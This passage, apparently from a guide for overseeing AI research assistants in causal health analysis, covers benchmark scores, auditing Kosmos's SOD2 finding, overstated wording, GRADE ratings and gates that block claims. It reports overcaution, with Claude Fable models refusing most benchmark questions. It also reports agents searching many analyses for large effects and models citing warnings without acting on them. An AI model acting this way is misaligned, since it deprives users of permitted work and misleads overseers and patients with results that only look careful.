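This all-or-nothing rule makes long analyses hard to pass. A model that gets each of six independent decisions right 81% of the time will pass about 28% of the time (0.81⁶). To pass half the time, it would need to be right 89% of the time on each decision. Real decisions aren't independent or equally hard, but the arithmetic shows how a model can get most decisions right and still usually reach the wrong answer.

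### The scores

OpenAI has published two sets of results. The June figures come from Li and Ho, and the later ones come from the launch page for its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Published | Pass rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | June 2026 | 4.9% (2.7% to 7.4%) |
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 12.0% (8.2% to 16.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June 2026 | 16.0% (11.0% to 21.2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 28.7% (22.5% to 35.1%) |
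| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | June 2026 | 31.5% (24.3% to 38.9%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 32.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 37.1% |

OpenAI doesn't explain why Sol's score rose from 28.7% to 32.3%. If it again ran each problem about ten times, chance would rarely move the average that far, so the settings, the problems or the grading probably changed. A footnote on the launch page refers to "GeneBench Pro v13", where "v13" may be a version number. A blog post by Vellum, an AI software company, gives 37.8% for Astra and the old 28.7% for Sol, so OpenAI may have revised its table after the launch. The safest comparison is between the two September scores, in which Astra leads Sol by 4.8 percentage points.

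A change of benchmark version can matter much more than that. The original GeneBench had 103 problems. For the new benchmark, Li and Ho dropped three, substantially redesigned 54 and added 29. GPT-5.5 Pro's pass rate was 33.2% on the original and 20.5% on the new one. An overseer who compared scores across the two versions could easily mistake a better model for a worse one.

Performance also depends on a model's settings. In June, Sol passed 28.7% of the time at its highest reasoning level and 3.7% with no step-by-step reasoning. An assistant built on a strong model may therefore perform like a weak one if its developer has limited the reasoning to save money.

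OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) suggested that models might come close to a perfect score by the end of the year, but Astra's September score was well short of that. Astra's improvement over Sol was much smaller on GeneBench-Pro than on Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific research workflows in the same September table, where Astra scored 64.6% and Sol 22.4%.

OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it came first on Terminal-Bench Science in the November tests. The other main science test in that report covers physics, and neither result can substitute for a GeneBench-Pro score.

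An overseer's impression of a single model also depends on the test. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench leaderboard* (2026) lists GPT-6 Astra at 79% on a set of bioinformatics investigations, about twice its GeneBench-Pro score. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first with 81%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either of Astra's scores, so an overseer should check whether the test resembles the work the assistant will do.

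### Noticing a problem without acting on it

Li and Ho's main finding about the failures is that models often notice a warning sign but don't change the analysis enough to deal with it. They call this the gap between noticing and acting.

In one problem, a model has to estimate how a genetic variant affects the amount of a protein. The laboratory measured the protein through six fragments, called peptides. The variant distorts the measurement of some of these peptides, much like the GDF-15 variant described earlier.

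GPT-5.5 excluded four faulty calibration runs and corrected for differences between laboratory plates. It then averaged all six peptides, including those that responded differently to the variant. GPT-5.6 Sol made similar corrections but also compared the variant's effect on each peptide. The effect on two peptides differed from the effect on the rest, so it dropped those two and averaged the other four.

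For example, suppose four peptides correctly show that each copy of the variant raises the protein by 0.10 units, and the other two falsely show that it lowers the protein by 0.20. The average of all six is zero, so a model that had carefully cleaned the data would still report that the variant has no effect, and an MR study based on that result would have no usable instrument.

GPT-5.5 made a similar mistake in a problem about a drug whose effect took 90 days to appear. It allowed for the delay but used an ordinary survival model, even though a biomarker that changed during treatment also influenced who started the drug. Sol excluded 818 people who were already taking the drug at the start, then reweighted the rest to account for the biomarker.

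These examples help explain what goes wrong but don't show how often, because Li and Ho chose the runs. They also relied on the models' own accounts of their reasoning. Lex Flagel, one of the benchmark's outside reviewers, had a somewhat different impression. He told OpenAI that most of the agents seemed to fail on discrepancies in the data and "aren't cautious enough". The difference matters because models that don't look hard enough for problems in the data need a different remedy from models that find them and carry on anyway.

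Because of this gap, a list of warnings in a report is weak evidence of a careful analysis. An assistant might write that the MR-Egger intercept suggests pleiotropy, then give the same inverse-variance weighted estimate it would have given anyway. The warning makes the report look more trustworthy without improving the estimate. The overseer should check whether the assistant changed anything because of the warning or gave a reason for changing nothing.

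Running the assistant again may not help either. GPT-5.6 Sol failed all of its roughly ten attempts on 45.7% of the problems, and passed at least half of its attempts on 30.2%. If five runs of an assistant agree, they may all have made the same wrong choice.

### What a pass rate leaves out

Li and Ho deliberately chose hard problems and planted traps in them, so a pass rate of 37.1% doesn't mean that 63% of an assistant's reports are wrong. Routine analyses may go much better. But Li and Ho acknowledge that their problems don't reproduce the missing documentation, scale and odd irregularities of real studies, which could make real work harder.

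Simulation also guarantees that each problem has an answer. Li and Ho removed or rewrote problems whose data couldn't support a single defensible estimate. In a biobank, the correct conclusion is often that the question can't be answered from the data, and the benchmark can't measure whether an assistant would say so. It also can't measure whether the assistant would turn a correct estimate into bad advice, because the task ends with the estimate.

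Pass-or-fail grading hides the size and source of errors. A run that makes five good decisions and one bad one scores the same as a run that fails immediately. An estimate just outside the tolerance also scores the same as one with the wrong sign, although only the wrong sign would lead someone to block a protein they should activate.

The answer key can also be wrong. Outside experts reviewed 82 of the 129 problems and found faults in some of them. In one, the reference answer came from a faulty version of a standard method for estimating genetic correlation. In an MR problem, a reviewer objected that several reasonable approaches could give answers different from the graded one, so Li and Ho specified the quantity more exactly. That made the grading fairer, but it also meant the model no longer had to make some of the decisions an analyst normally would.

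Similar faults may remain among the 47 problems that had no outside review. Sol scored higher on those problems (34.1%) than on the reviewed ones (25.7%), which offers some indirect reassurance because wrong answer keys should usually lower the pass rate. But the unreviewed problems may have been easier, and the intervals around the two scores overlap.

OpenAI designed the benchmark, ran the tests and sells the models that scored highest. It also used its own models to find weaknesses in draft problems and make them harder, and suspected this might put those models at a disadvantage. Competing models still did no better than OpenAI's models of the same period. That result doesn't settle the question of bias, because OpenAI also chose the testing software and has kept 69 problems private. Keeping problems private stops future models from learning the answers, but it also stops outsiders from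 checking the results.

OpenAI gave Artificial Analysis 50 other problems for independent testing. They are harder than average, and Sol passed only 16.3% of them in OpenAI's June tests. So an independent score well below 28.7% wouldn't show that OpenAI had exaggerated. The September table omits GeneBench-Pro scores for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 because those models refused most of the questions, so it can't show whether OpenAI's models are the best at this work.

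There is no human pass rate for comparison. The paper estimates that an expert would need 10 to 40 hours for a typical problem, while OpenAI's announcement gives 20 to 40. One reviewer thought a graduate student would struggle without an experienced supervisor, and an expert working alone might also fail many of these problems. The low scores are a reason to check an assistant's work, but they don't show that a person would have done better.

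There is even less evidence on MR specifically. Li and Ho give no separate score for the six causal-mapping problems, and each problem would count for 17 percentage points of such a score. No agent was reliable on the simulated biobanks of Margolis and colleagues, which are closer to the overseer's problem.

### Seeing causes that aren't there and searching for results

Much simpler tests can also reveal poor causal judgement. Suppose 80 patients take a tablet and 60 recover, while 20 patients take nothing and 15 recover. The recovery rate is 75% in both groups, so these figures are no evidence that the tablet works. People often think it works anyway, because the 60 patients who took it and recovered stand out.

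*Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (Carro et al., 2025) tested language models on 1,000 medical scenarios in which the information didn't establish that a treatment worked. All the models tended to infer an effect anyway. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do better. The task also asked them to judge a description rather than analyse a dataset. With a dataset, a model that can write code can compute the recovery rates with and without the treatment instead of relying on impressions.

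An assistant that writes code can also try many analyses and report the most striking one. Asher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, using data from published political science studies that had found little or no effect. When they openly pressed the two coding agents for a significant result, the agents generally refused. But when they described the task as responsible reporting of uncertainty and asked for the upper end of the plausible estimates, the agents tried many versions of the analysis and picked out large effects.

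An overseer could unintentionally trigger the same behaviour by asking a reasonable question, such as "How large could the benefit of this nutrient be?" An assistant may answer it by running 20 versions of the analysis and choosing the largest estimate. Suppose the nutrient has no effect and each version has a standard error of 0.05 on the log odds scale. If the 20 versions were independent, the largest estimate would average about 0.09, an odds ratio of 1.10. Real versions overlap, so the exaggeration would be smaller, but it would still come entirely from choosing the largest estimate.

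The refusals are encouraging because they suggest that the agents recognise misconduct when someone names it. They are less useful against searches that nobody recognises as misconduct. The choice of data can also produce a false result even when nobody is searching for one, as in the comparison of MRAgent and MR-MAS described earlier.

### Auditing the SOD2 finding

Kosmos, an assistant from Edison Scientific, provides a real case to audit. A user gives it a dataset and a broad objective, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing data, searching the literature and writing a report. Mitchener and colleagues (2025) present seven of its findings in *Kosmos*. One is that higher blood levels of the protein SOD2 may reduce fibrosis (the build-up of scar tissue) in the heart.

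SOD2 is an enzyme that protects mitochondria, the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy, from damage by reactive forms of oxygen. Kosmos's finding about SOD2 could easily become advice to take an antioxidant supplement. An overseer can test that advice by reviewing what Kosmos did.

Kosmos used Mendelian randomization (MR) to look for blood proteins that affect a heart measurement, and the scientists had told it which software to use. That was sensible because it left fewer ways for the analysis to go wrong. But it means the result is evidence of how well Kosmos can carry out a chosen method, not how well it can choose one.

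Kosmos tried colocalization on the SOD2 and heart signals, but the analysis failed. Kosmos then moved to fine-mapping, which estimates the probability that each variant in a region causes a signal.

An overseer needs to know what "failed" means here, which the log of the run should show. If the software crashed or the data were in the wrong format, trying another method was a good response, and better than the inaction Li and Ho describe. If the test ran properly and didn't support a shared variant, that was evidence against the finding, and switching to a more favourable test would be a form of searching for a result.

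The replacement also has to address the original question. Fine-mapping SOD2 levels alone can identify a variant that likely affects the protein's levels, but it can't show whether the same variant affects the heart. To find that out, the assistant has to fine-map both signals and compare them. Otherwise, neighbouring variants could produce the result, as in the *APOE* example.

Kosmos estimated an effect of −0.231, meaning that higher SOD2 went with a lower value of the heart measurement. The human analysis estimated −0.258, and the two analyses shared 31 of 32 proteins.

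This is good evidence that Kosmos ran the analysis competently. The estimates differ by only about 10%. Sampling error doesn't explain the gap when two analyses use the same data, so it probably comes from choices such as which variants to include.

Kosmos also proposed a mechanism for the variant that relied on a binding site, a place where one molecule attaches to another, but the evidence didn't support that site. The MR estimate doesn't depend on this claim, so an overseer can remove the claim without rejecting the estimate. But a detailed mechanism makes a statistical result more persuasive, so a reader who believed in the binding site would have been too confident in the whole finding.

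### Why the matching estimates are not a replication

The human and the AI used the same data and method, so if the variants affect the heart by a path that doesn't involve SOD2, both estimates are wrong in the same direction. In the earlier worked example, where half of the variant's effect on disease bypassed the nutrient, a second analyst would get the same wrong Wald ratio.

An example with invented probabilities shows how strongly the agreement supports the finding. Suppose that, before seeing the human result, an overseer thinks the finding has a 50% chance of being true, a 30% chance of being false because of a problem in the data or method, and a 20% chance of being false because Kosmos carried out the analysis incorrectly. A matching human result is almost certain in the first two cases but has perhaps a 5% chance in the third.

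| Explanation | Before the match | After the match |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is true | 50% | 62% |
| The data or method misled both | 30% | 37% |
| Kosmos made a mistake | 20% | 1% |

The match nearly eliminates the third explanation but can't distinguish between the first two. Even a hundred more analysts using the same data and method couldn't raise the overseer's confidence above 62.5%. A different kind of evidence could, such as an analysis of another population that measures the protein differently.

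The genetic link to the heart measurement wasn't new either. *Genetics of myocardial interstitial fibrosis in the human heart* (Nauffal et al., 2023) reported a GWAS of that measurement in 41,505 UK Biobank participants and found 11 regions, one of which pointed to the *SOD2* gene. Linking the region to the amount of protein in the blood adds information, but an overseer shouldn't count the GWAS and an MR analysis built on the same participants as separate discoveries.

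### From blood SOD2 to a supplement

The enzyme SOD2 works inside mitochondria, so its level in blood is a poor guide to what it does. The SOD2 in blood may have leaked from damaged cells. A common variant in the *SOD2* gene changes the part of the protein that directs it into mitochondria. A variant like that could in principle leave less enzyme in mitochondria and more elsewhere, so a higher blood level wouldn't necessarily mean better protection. The *IL6R* variants described earlier show that such a mismatch between blood level and function is plausible. An overseer should ask which variants the analysis used and what they do to the enzyme in heart muscle.

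The outcome in Kosmos's analysis is also indirect. It is T1 time, a property of heart tissue measured by MRI. Fibrosis tends to lengthen it, but so does swelling, and iron shortens it. Two of the 11 regions found by Nauffal and colleagues contain genes that control iron levels, so some of the genetic influence on T1 time has little to do with fibrosis. Even a real reduction in fibrosis would not show that patients live longer or have less heart failure.

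Recommending a supplement requires further assumptions. Digestion breaks down most of a swallowed enzyme, and any that reached the blood intact would still have to enter heart cells and then their mitochondria. An antioxidant vitamin wouldn't raise SOD2, so the MR estimate doesn't apply to it. The trials of beta-carotene and vitamin E show how badly general reasoning about antioxidants can predict a tablet's effects.

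Kosmos works with data and papers, so it couldn't test the finding in a laboratory. Older experiments show that the enzyme SOD2 matters to the heart, since mice without it die soon after birth with enlarged, failing hearts. But having no SOD2 is very different from being a healthy adult with slightly less of it, and these experiments don't show that extra SOD2 helps. A more relevant experiment would raise SOD2 in the heart muscle of adult animals with fibrosis and then measure the scar tissue directly. If the scarring decreased, that would support developing a treatment that delivers the enzyme to heart cells, which no ordinary supplement does.

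On the claim levels used earlier, the finding stops well below advice.

| Claim level | The SOD2 version | How far the evidence goes |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Variants near *SOD2* are linked with T1 time. | Good support from the GWAS |
| Causal effect of a trait | More SOD2 in the blood lowers T1 time. | Suggestive, but it depends on a shared variant and on no other path to the heart |
| Effect of a named intervention | A given supplement reduces heart fibrosis. | No direct evidence |
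| Recommendation | People at risk of heart disease should take it. | No basis |

A fair summary would be that genetic data are compatible with a protective role for SOD2 in the heart, and that this is worth testing in an experiment. Mitchener and colleagues cautiously say that SOD2 "may" reduce fibrosis. AI summaries often drop such qualifiers, and the next person to summarize the finding could easily do the same.

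### Accuracy by type of statement

Mitchener and colleagues also had scientists check 102 statements from Kosmos's reports. Overall, 79.4% were accurate, but accuracy varied greatly by type of statement. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, and the intervals show the uncertainty due to the small samples.

| Type of statement | Accurate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74% to 92% |
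| Literature | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64% to 92% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36% to 77% |

A data-analysis statement reports what the data show, such as an estimate of −0.231. A literature statement reports what earlier papers found. A synthesis statement combines results into an interpretation, such as the claim that SOD2 protects the heart. Advice to take a supplement would be a more ambitious synthesis.

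The ordering makes sense, because an interpretation can be wrong even when every fact behind it is right. It also fits GeneBench-Pro, where models often handle individual steps well but draw the wrong conclusion from them. But only 19 of the statements were syntheses, so the true rate for syntheses could be anywhere from well under half to nearly as high as the rate for data analysis. The reports also came from a single system in 2025, and newer assistants may do better.

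Even if each data-analysis statement has an 85.5% chance of being right, a conclusion that depends on five of them has only a 46% chance (0.855⁵) that all five are right, assuming their errors are independent. Errors in one report probably cluster, which would make that chance higher. An overseer with an hour to check a report should still start with the recommendation and trace it back to the few results it depends on, because a random sample of statements would mostly contain accurate ones.

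## How the report should state what is and is not known

An overseer who has checked the analysis must also check the sentences that describe it. Wording can turn an association into advice without changing any numbers, and researchers, press officers and journalists wrote this way long before language models existed.

### How findings grow in the retelling

*Causal and Associational Language in Observational Health Research* (Haber, Wieten and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,170 observational papers from 18 leading medical and public health journals. Reviewers rated how strongly the main sentence of each abstract implied that the exposure caused the outcome. They rated 52% of the sentences moderate or strong, and only 14% as having no causal implication. About a third of the abstracts also recommended some action. In 44.5% of those, the recommendation implied causation more strongly than the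 finding did. For example, the finding might be worded as "associated with" and the recommendation as "should".

These ratings are subjective, and two reviewers working independently gave the main sentence the same score only 35% of the time. Reviewers also disagreed about "associate", by far the most common linking word, which 26 of 47 thought had at least some causal meaning. An assistant that replaces "causes" with "is associated with" may therefore not weaken the claim for readers.

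Unlike that review, *Causal language and strength of inference in academic and media articles* (Haber, Smith and colleagues, 2018) assessed whether the evidence justified the wording. It covered 50 of the health studies that people shared most on social media in 2015. Reviewers thought the language was too strong for the evidence in 34% of the studies and 48% of the news articles about them.

Much of the exaggeration in news starts in press releases. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 releases from British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. Of the releases about correlational studies, 33% made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When a release exaggerated in this way, 81% of the news stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. This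 is itself an association, and press officers and journalists might each exaggerate an exciting study independently. But copying is a likely explanation, because journalists often work directly from the release.

Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in a randomized trial of 312 press releases, reported in *Claims of causality in health news*. For each release, they suggested wording that matched the evidence, a statement about whether the study could show causation, both, or neither. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of news stories when they had suggested wording and in 52% when they hadn't. The difference was small partly because press offices could refuse the suggestions and many of the releases without suggested wording were already cautious. In a comparison based on what the releases actually contained, the figures were 60% and 32%, but that comparison wasn't randomized.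 Releases with claims that matched the evidence got about as much coverage as the others.

### What language models add

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three changes: dropping limits on whom a finding covers, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a description into advice. In one trial, dulaglutide, given once a week at one of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" without mentioning the doses, the duration or the comparison with placebo.

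DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while the Claude models' summaries didn't differ significantly from the originals. For full articles, the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts'. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. The test was strict, since it counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" as an overgeneralization, which few readers would call an exaggeration.

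Those models are now old, but newer ones have related problems. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four models, including GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, business data that couldn't support a causal conclusion. The models named a specific problem, such as a confounder, in 92% to 100% of responses when asked to examine causal relationships, but in only 7% to 18% when asked for management advice.

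In the five scenarios that asked for a recommendation or help in justifying one, 1 of 200 responses named a problem. In the sixth, which asked how the company should judge the evidence, 34 of 40 did. Asking the models to reconsider their advice "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate to between 73% and 100%. The increase is partly due to the wording, because only the follow-up prompt mentioned causation, but users who want advice often don't mention it either. An overseer can't assume that a model will volunteer a problem it can identify, so the required format has to include a question about such problems.

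### The parts of a conclusion

A conclusion should have seven parts. The examples come from a constructed study of a nutrient called N.

| Part | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim level | The highest of the four levels that the evidence supports | Association |
| Intervention actually studied | The dose, form and duration, or a statement that nobody received one | None; the biobank measured blood levels once |
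| Estimate | The result with its interval, units and comparison | Risk ratio for a heart attack 0.80 (0.73 to 0.88), above-median compared with lower levels |
| Absolute effect | Events per 1,000 people over a stated time | 8 compared with 10 over five years |
| Strongest rival explanation | The likeliest way to get this result if N does nothing, with the evidence for it | People with high levels exercise more |
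| Trials | Results for the same or the most similar intervention, and how it differed | One small trial of N tablets |
| What would overturn the claim | A result that someone could recognize if it appeared | A trial that rules out a 20% reduction |

Here, a 20% reduction from 10 heart attacks in 1,000 people is only 2 fewer in 1,000. For an association, the report should call this a difference between groups and not say that N "prevents" two heart attacks. If the assistant also predicts what a tablet would do, it should include the wider prediction interval described earlier.

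The entry on trials needs particular care. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current models, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied 40 questions taken from new papers on language models. The models described a cited paper as a near match 43 times, and 34 of those descriptions were wrong. When the models checked the papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 false matches. A medical assistant could make the same kind of mistake by treating a trial of a different dose as a test of the tablet it recommends.

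Zyskind also tried two remedies. Telling six systems to begin with their judgement increased the share of answers that plainly described an open question as unresolved, from 52% to 63%. Using a fixed template to build the answer from the models' separate judgements and paper checks raised that share to 92%. An overseer could similarly have the assistant record each trial's dose, participants and outcome separately, then have ordinary software copy those entries into the report.

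### An overconfident paragraph, rewritten

Suppose the assistant's report on N ends like this:

> Our analysis of 200,000 adults shows that N protects the heart. High levels cut heart attacks by 20% (p < 0.001), and genetic evidence confirms the link. Earlier studies found the same. Adults should take N daily. As with all observational studies, residual confounding is possible.

A better version, using the same constructed evidence, would be:

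> People with higher blood levels of N had fewer heart attacks, but this study cannot show whether taking N prevents them. Over five years, after adjustment, 8 per 1,000 people with above-median levels had a heart attack, compared with 10 per 1,000 people with lower levels. The difference was 2 per 1,000 (1 to 3), a risk ratio of 0.80 (0.73 to 0.88). The biobank measured N once and did not give anyone supplements. Exercise is the strongest alternative explanation. Adjusting for self-reported exercise moved the ratio from 0.72 to 0.80, and better measurements might move it closer to 1. The genetic estimate was compatible with no effect (odds ratio 0.95 per SD, 0.88 to 1.03). In the only trial of N tablets, 19 of 5,000 people on the tablets and 20 of 5,000 on placebo had a heart attack within two years (risk ratio 0.95, 0.51 to 1.78). The evidence may justify a longer trial that could confirm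 or rule out a 20% reduction, but it does not justify advice to take N.

| First version | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "shows that N protects the heart" | An association, in the past tense | The study compared people who already had different levels. |
| "cut heart attacks by 20%" | 8 compared with 10 per 1,000 | "Cut" implies causation, and the percentage hides the low starting risk. |
| "p < 0.001" | Confidence intervals | A p-value doesn't give the size of the difference or its uncertainty. |
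| "genetic evidence confirms the link" | The genetic estimate | Its interval includes no effect. |
| "Earlier research agrees" | The trial's results | Several cohorts can share a bias, and only the trial tested tablets. |
| "Adults should take N daily" | A possible case for a trial | Nobody has shown a benefit or weighed it against harms and costs. |
| "residual confounding is possible" | Exercise, with numbers | The original warning would fit almost any observational study. |
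| No test of the claim | A result that would overturn it | Readers can tell what evidence to look for. |

The new version is much longer, so a short summary should keep its first sentence, which contains the finding and its main limit. At 10 heart attacks per 1,000 people, the proposed trial would need about 31,000 participants for five years to rule out a 20% reduction, even if both groups had the same rate. The assistant should therefore also suggest a cheaper check, such as comparing siblings with different levels of N.

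### Rating certainty with GRADE

Many guideline panels use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) to rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. A high rating means the raters are very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate.

*Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version of GRADE. Randomized trials start at high certainty, and observational studies of interventions start at low because the groups may differ in ways that adjustment doesn't remove. Raters lower the certainty for risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistent results, publication bias, or indirectness (the studies don't quite match the question). They can raise it when a rigorous observational study finds a large effect or a dose-response gradient.

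Under GRADE, the biobank evidence for the claim that N tablets prevent heart attacks would start at low certainty. It would drop to very low for indirectness, because the study measured blood levels and the claim is about tablets. The risk ratio of 0.80 wouldn't raise the rating, since GRADE conventionally requires at least a doubling or halving of risk for a large effect. The report should attach the rating to this claim specifically, because an overseer could be much more certain that the association exists than that the tablets prevent heart attacks.

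Low-certainty evidence can still support a recommendation. According to HIFA's *BMJ: Final papers on GRADE*, high or moderate certainty typically supports strong recommendations, while low or very low certainty leads to conditional ones. If an assistant writes only "recommended", readers can't tell which kind it means.

Experts disagree about what rating observational studies should start with, and *Assessing causality in epidemiology* notes criticism of starting them below trials. One alternative is to use ROBINS-I, a detailed tool that counts confounding as part of a study's risk of bias, so that raters can start at high and take levels off. Guyatt and colleagues say that both routes should lead to the same final rating, but they cite evidence that review teams often use the first version of ROBINS-I incorrectly. The starting point can matter in practice, because a rater who starts at high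 and takes off one level for confounding ends at moderate, while a rater who starts at low needs a special reason to reach moderate.

Practice varies even more for Mendelian randomization (MR). *Causal risk factors for asthma in Mendelian randomization studies* applied GRADE directly and rated about a quarter of the evidence high. *Risk factors for prostate cancer* used a separate scale, on which evidence is "robust" if every MR method gives a significant result in the same direction. That standard is too generous because all the methods can share an error, as in the earlier example, where each gave twice the true effect.

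*Adiposity and cancer*, a 2026 review, allowed a high rating only if Mendelian randomization (MR) results had the same direction as the cohort results. But it counted a change in risk of just over 10% as large, which is far below GRADE's threshold. *Gut microbiota-derived tryptophan metabolites in cardiovascular disease* (2026) put MR studies with sensitivity analyses in its top category, "causal evidence", alongside randomized trials and some adjusted cohort studies.

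"High certainty" can therefore mean very different things, even in reviews that cite GRADE. An assistant should state the starting certainty level and the reason for each change to it. It should rate MR separately for each claim level, since MR is only indirect evidence about the effect of a tablet.

### Whether readers notice caveats

An obvious objection is that writers paste in caveats and readers ignore them, and there is some evidence for both. About a quarter of the papers that Haber, Wieten and colleagues reviewed in full explicitly warned about causal inference, yet causal implications were common across the sample. In Adams and colleagues' trial, when a press release contained a statement about causation, only about 20% of news stories repeated it. Almost no stories included such a statement when the release didn't, so putting one in the release may have had some effect.

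The main claim therefore has to be accurate without a later caveat. Slightly softening the verb may not be enough. Adams and colleagues grouped "can increase" with "increases", and "may increase" with "is associated with", based on earlier research into which phrases readers treat as equivalent. So changing "N cuts heart attacks" to "N can cut heart attacks" would do little to change how readers understand the claim.

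In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated different wordings of 18 research findings on five-point scales. Past-tense wording scored 0.36 points lower than general statements such as "statins reduce" risk on how widely the finding applied, and slightly higher on credibility. Wording with "might" or "the study suggests" scored lower on both. When asked how to report a significant result, 64% of people chose "this study suggests", and many criticized "might" as vague. Only 6% chose "is an effective treatment", while ChatGPT-5 chose it 52% of the time. The study measured impressions and preferences, and didn't test whether people understood what the research had established. The results still favour "people with higher levels had fewer heart attacks" over "N might protect the heart".

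An assistant could fill in every part of the template with boilerplate, writing "unmeasured confounding" and "a large trial" in every report. An overseer should send back any entry that would fit a different nutrient equally well.

### Whether to avoid the word "cause"

Some epidemiologists think that too much caution about causal words also does harm. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* reports that *JAMA* allows causal language only for randomized trials, and that *The New England Journal of Medicine* doesn't allow it for observational studies. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán argues that using euphemisms for causal words hides the research question. He thinks researchers who want to estimate a causal effect should say so, define it with a target trial, and explain how far their data fall short of that trial.

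Readers can often infer the research question from the analysis, even when the wording is unclear. Researchers who only want to know whether people with low levels of N have more heart attacks don't need to adjust for exercise, but adjusting makes sense if they want to know what N itself does. In the papers that Haber, Wieten and colleagues reviewed in full, 35% adjusted for ten or more variables and 80% discussed how the exposure might cause the outcome, but only 4% presented a formal causal model. They argue that indirect wording lets researchers imply causation while avoiding criticism of their causal methods. The term "risk factor" can have the same effect because it may mean either a useful predictor or something worth changing.

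The journals' restrictions address a real problem, since published claims often go beyond the evidence. But an assistant can use causal words to state the question without using them in the answer. It could write: "We wanted to know whether taking N reduces heart attacks. We cannot tell from this study, because it compared people's existing blood levels of N." Replacing "reduces" with "is associated with" in the first sentence would hide the gap between the question and the evidence, which the second sentence explains.

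Researchers still disagree about whether an observational study can ever justify a causal answer. Dahabreh and Bibbins-Domingo, in *Causal Inference About the Effects of Interventions From Observational Studies*, argue that carefully designed analyses can provide evidence about interventions when trials aren't feasible. A complete ban on causal answers from observational studies seems too strict, since researchers established that smoking causes lung cancer without assigning anyone to smoke. But for a nutrient, where a trial is usually possible and earlier cohort findings have often failed, an overseer should demand much stronger evidence before accepting the word "reduces" in the answer.

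## Checks that stop a claim, and who signs it off

Careful wording helps only if someone can also hold a report back. A gate is a point that a claim can't pass until it meets a rule the overseer fixed beforehand. Many current tools only give warnings. ToolUniverse's *Mendelian Randomization (Causal Inference from Genetic Instruments)* instructs AI agents to look up Mendelian randomization (MR) estimates instead of recalling them, and to "downgrade confidence" when methods disagree. Those are good habits, but the agent then writes its own verdict, and nothing prevents it from writing "supported" after a failed check. The instructions also wrongly treat a strong genetic correlation between two traits, together with a significant MR result, as evidence of causation. Variants that act through a common cause, such as body fat, could produce both.

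### Seven gates

| Gate | Input | Pass rule | If the claim fails | Software or judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Registered question | A dated plan with a target trial and one main result | The plan is older than the first look at the outcomes, and someone could carry out the intervention | The work counts as exploration and needs new data | Software checks the date; a person judges the question |
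| 2. Analysis log | The machine's record of every run | Every number in the report traces to a run, and the headline is the planned result | The overseer restores the planned result or orders a clean rerun | Software traces the numbers; a person judges reasons for changes |
| 3. MR diagnostics | The variants, both GWAS datasets and all results | The result survives every check in the plan | Software removes the causal conclusion | Software calculates and blocks; a person judges possible second paths |
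| 4. Earlier trials | Trial registries, papers and retraction notices | No adequate trial of the same intervention contradicts the claim | The trial's result replaces the claim | Software searches; a person judges how similar the trial is |
| 5. Size of effect | The estimate, dose and starting risk | The prediction reaches the smallest worthwhile benefit, and its interval excludes net harm | No recommendation, though a trial may still be worthwhile | Software calculates; people decide what is worthwhile |
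| 6. Rerun on other data | The same plan and a different cohort | The new estimate points the same way and excludes no effect | The claim stays tied to the first dataset | Software reruns; a person judges independence |
| 7. Expert sign-off | Everything above | A named expert accepts the claim in writing, after weighing harms, costs and alternatives | The claim drops to the highest level the expert accepts | Judgement |

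A failed check limits what the report may claim, but the work can continue at a lower claim level. A recommendation can be released only after it passes the last check.

For the first gate, overseers should keep their own register rather than rely on the approved research questions that UK Biobank publishes. *Safeguarding open science from exploitative practices* (2025) points out that researchers can add projects to an existing application without public disclosure. That makes it easier to invent a hypothesis after seeing the results and present it as the original one.

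At the third gate, the plan might require an F statistic above 10 in the group the claim is about and no apparent effect on age or sex. It might also require colocalization for any claim that rests on one region, and a result that persists without the variants linked to other causes of the disease. A missing result should count as a failure. In an example from ToolUniverse's instructions, an empty search result may mean only that the software didn't recognize the trait's name, but an agent could easily report it as "no effect".

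A check can block a true conclusion, as LDL cholesterol's result on the falsification test showed. The overseer should therefore treat a blocked claim as unresolved, and lift the block when someone produces new evidence but not when someone merely rewords the claim.

### One supplement claim at each gate

In this hypothetical example, an assistant studies a nutrient called M and reports that people over 65 should take 200 mg a day because it prevents 25% of hip fractures.

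The claim passes the first gate because the overseer registered a plan for that dose and outcome before the assistant saw any fracture data. At the second gate, the overseer finds 24 runs in the log. The planned analysis gave a risk ratio of 0.85 (0.76 to 0.95) for people with high blood levels compared with people with low levels. The 25% came from the 19th run, which included only women and left out four years of data. The overseer restores the 0.85.

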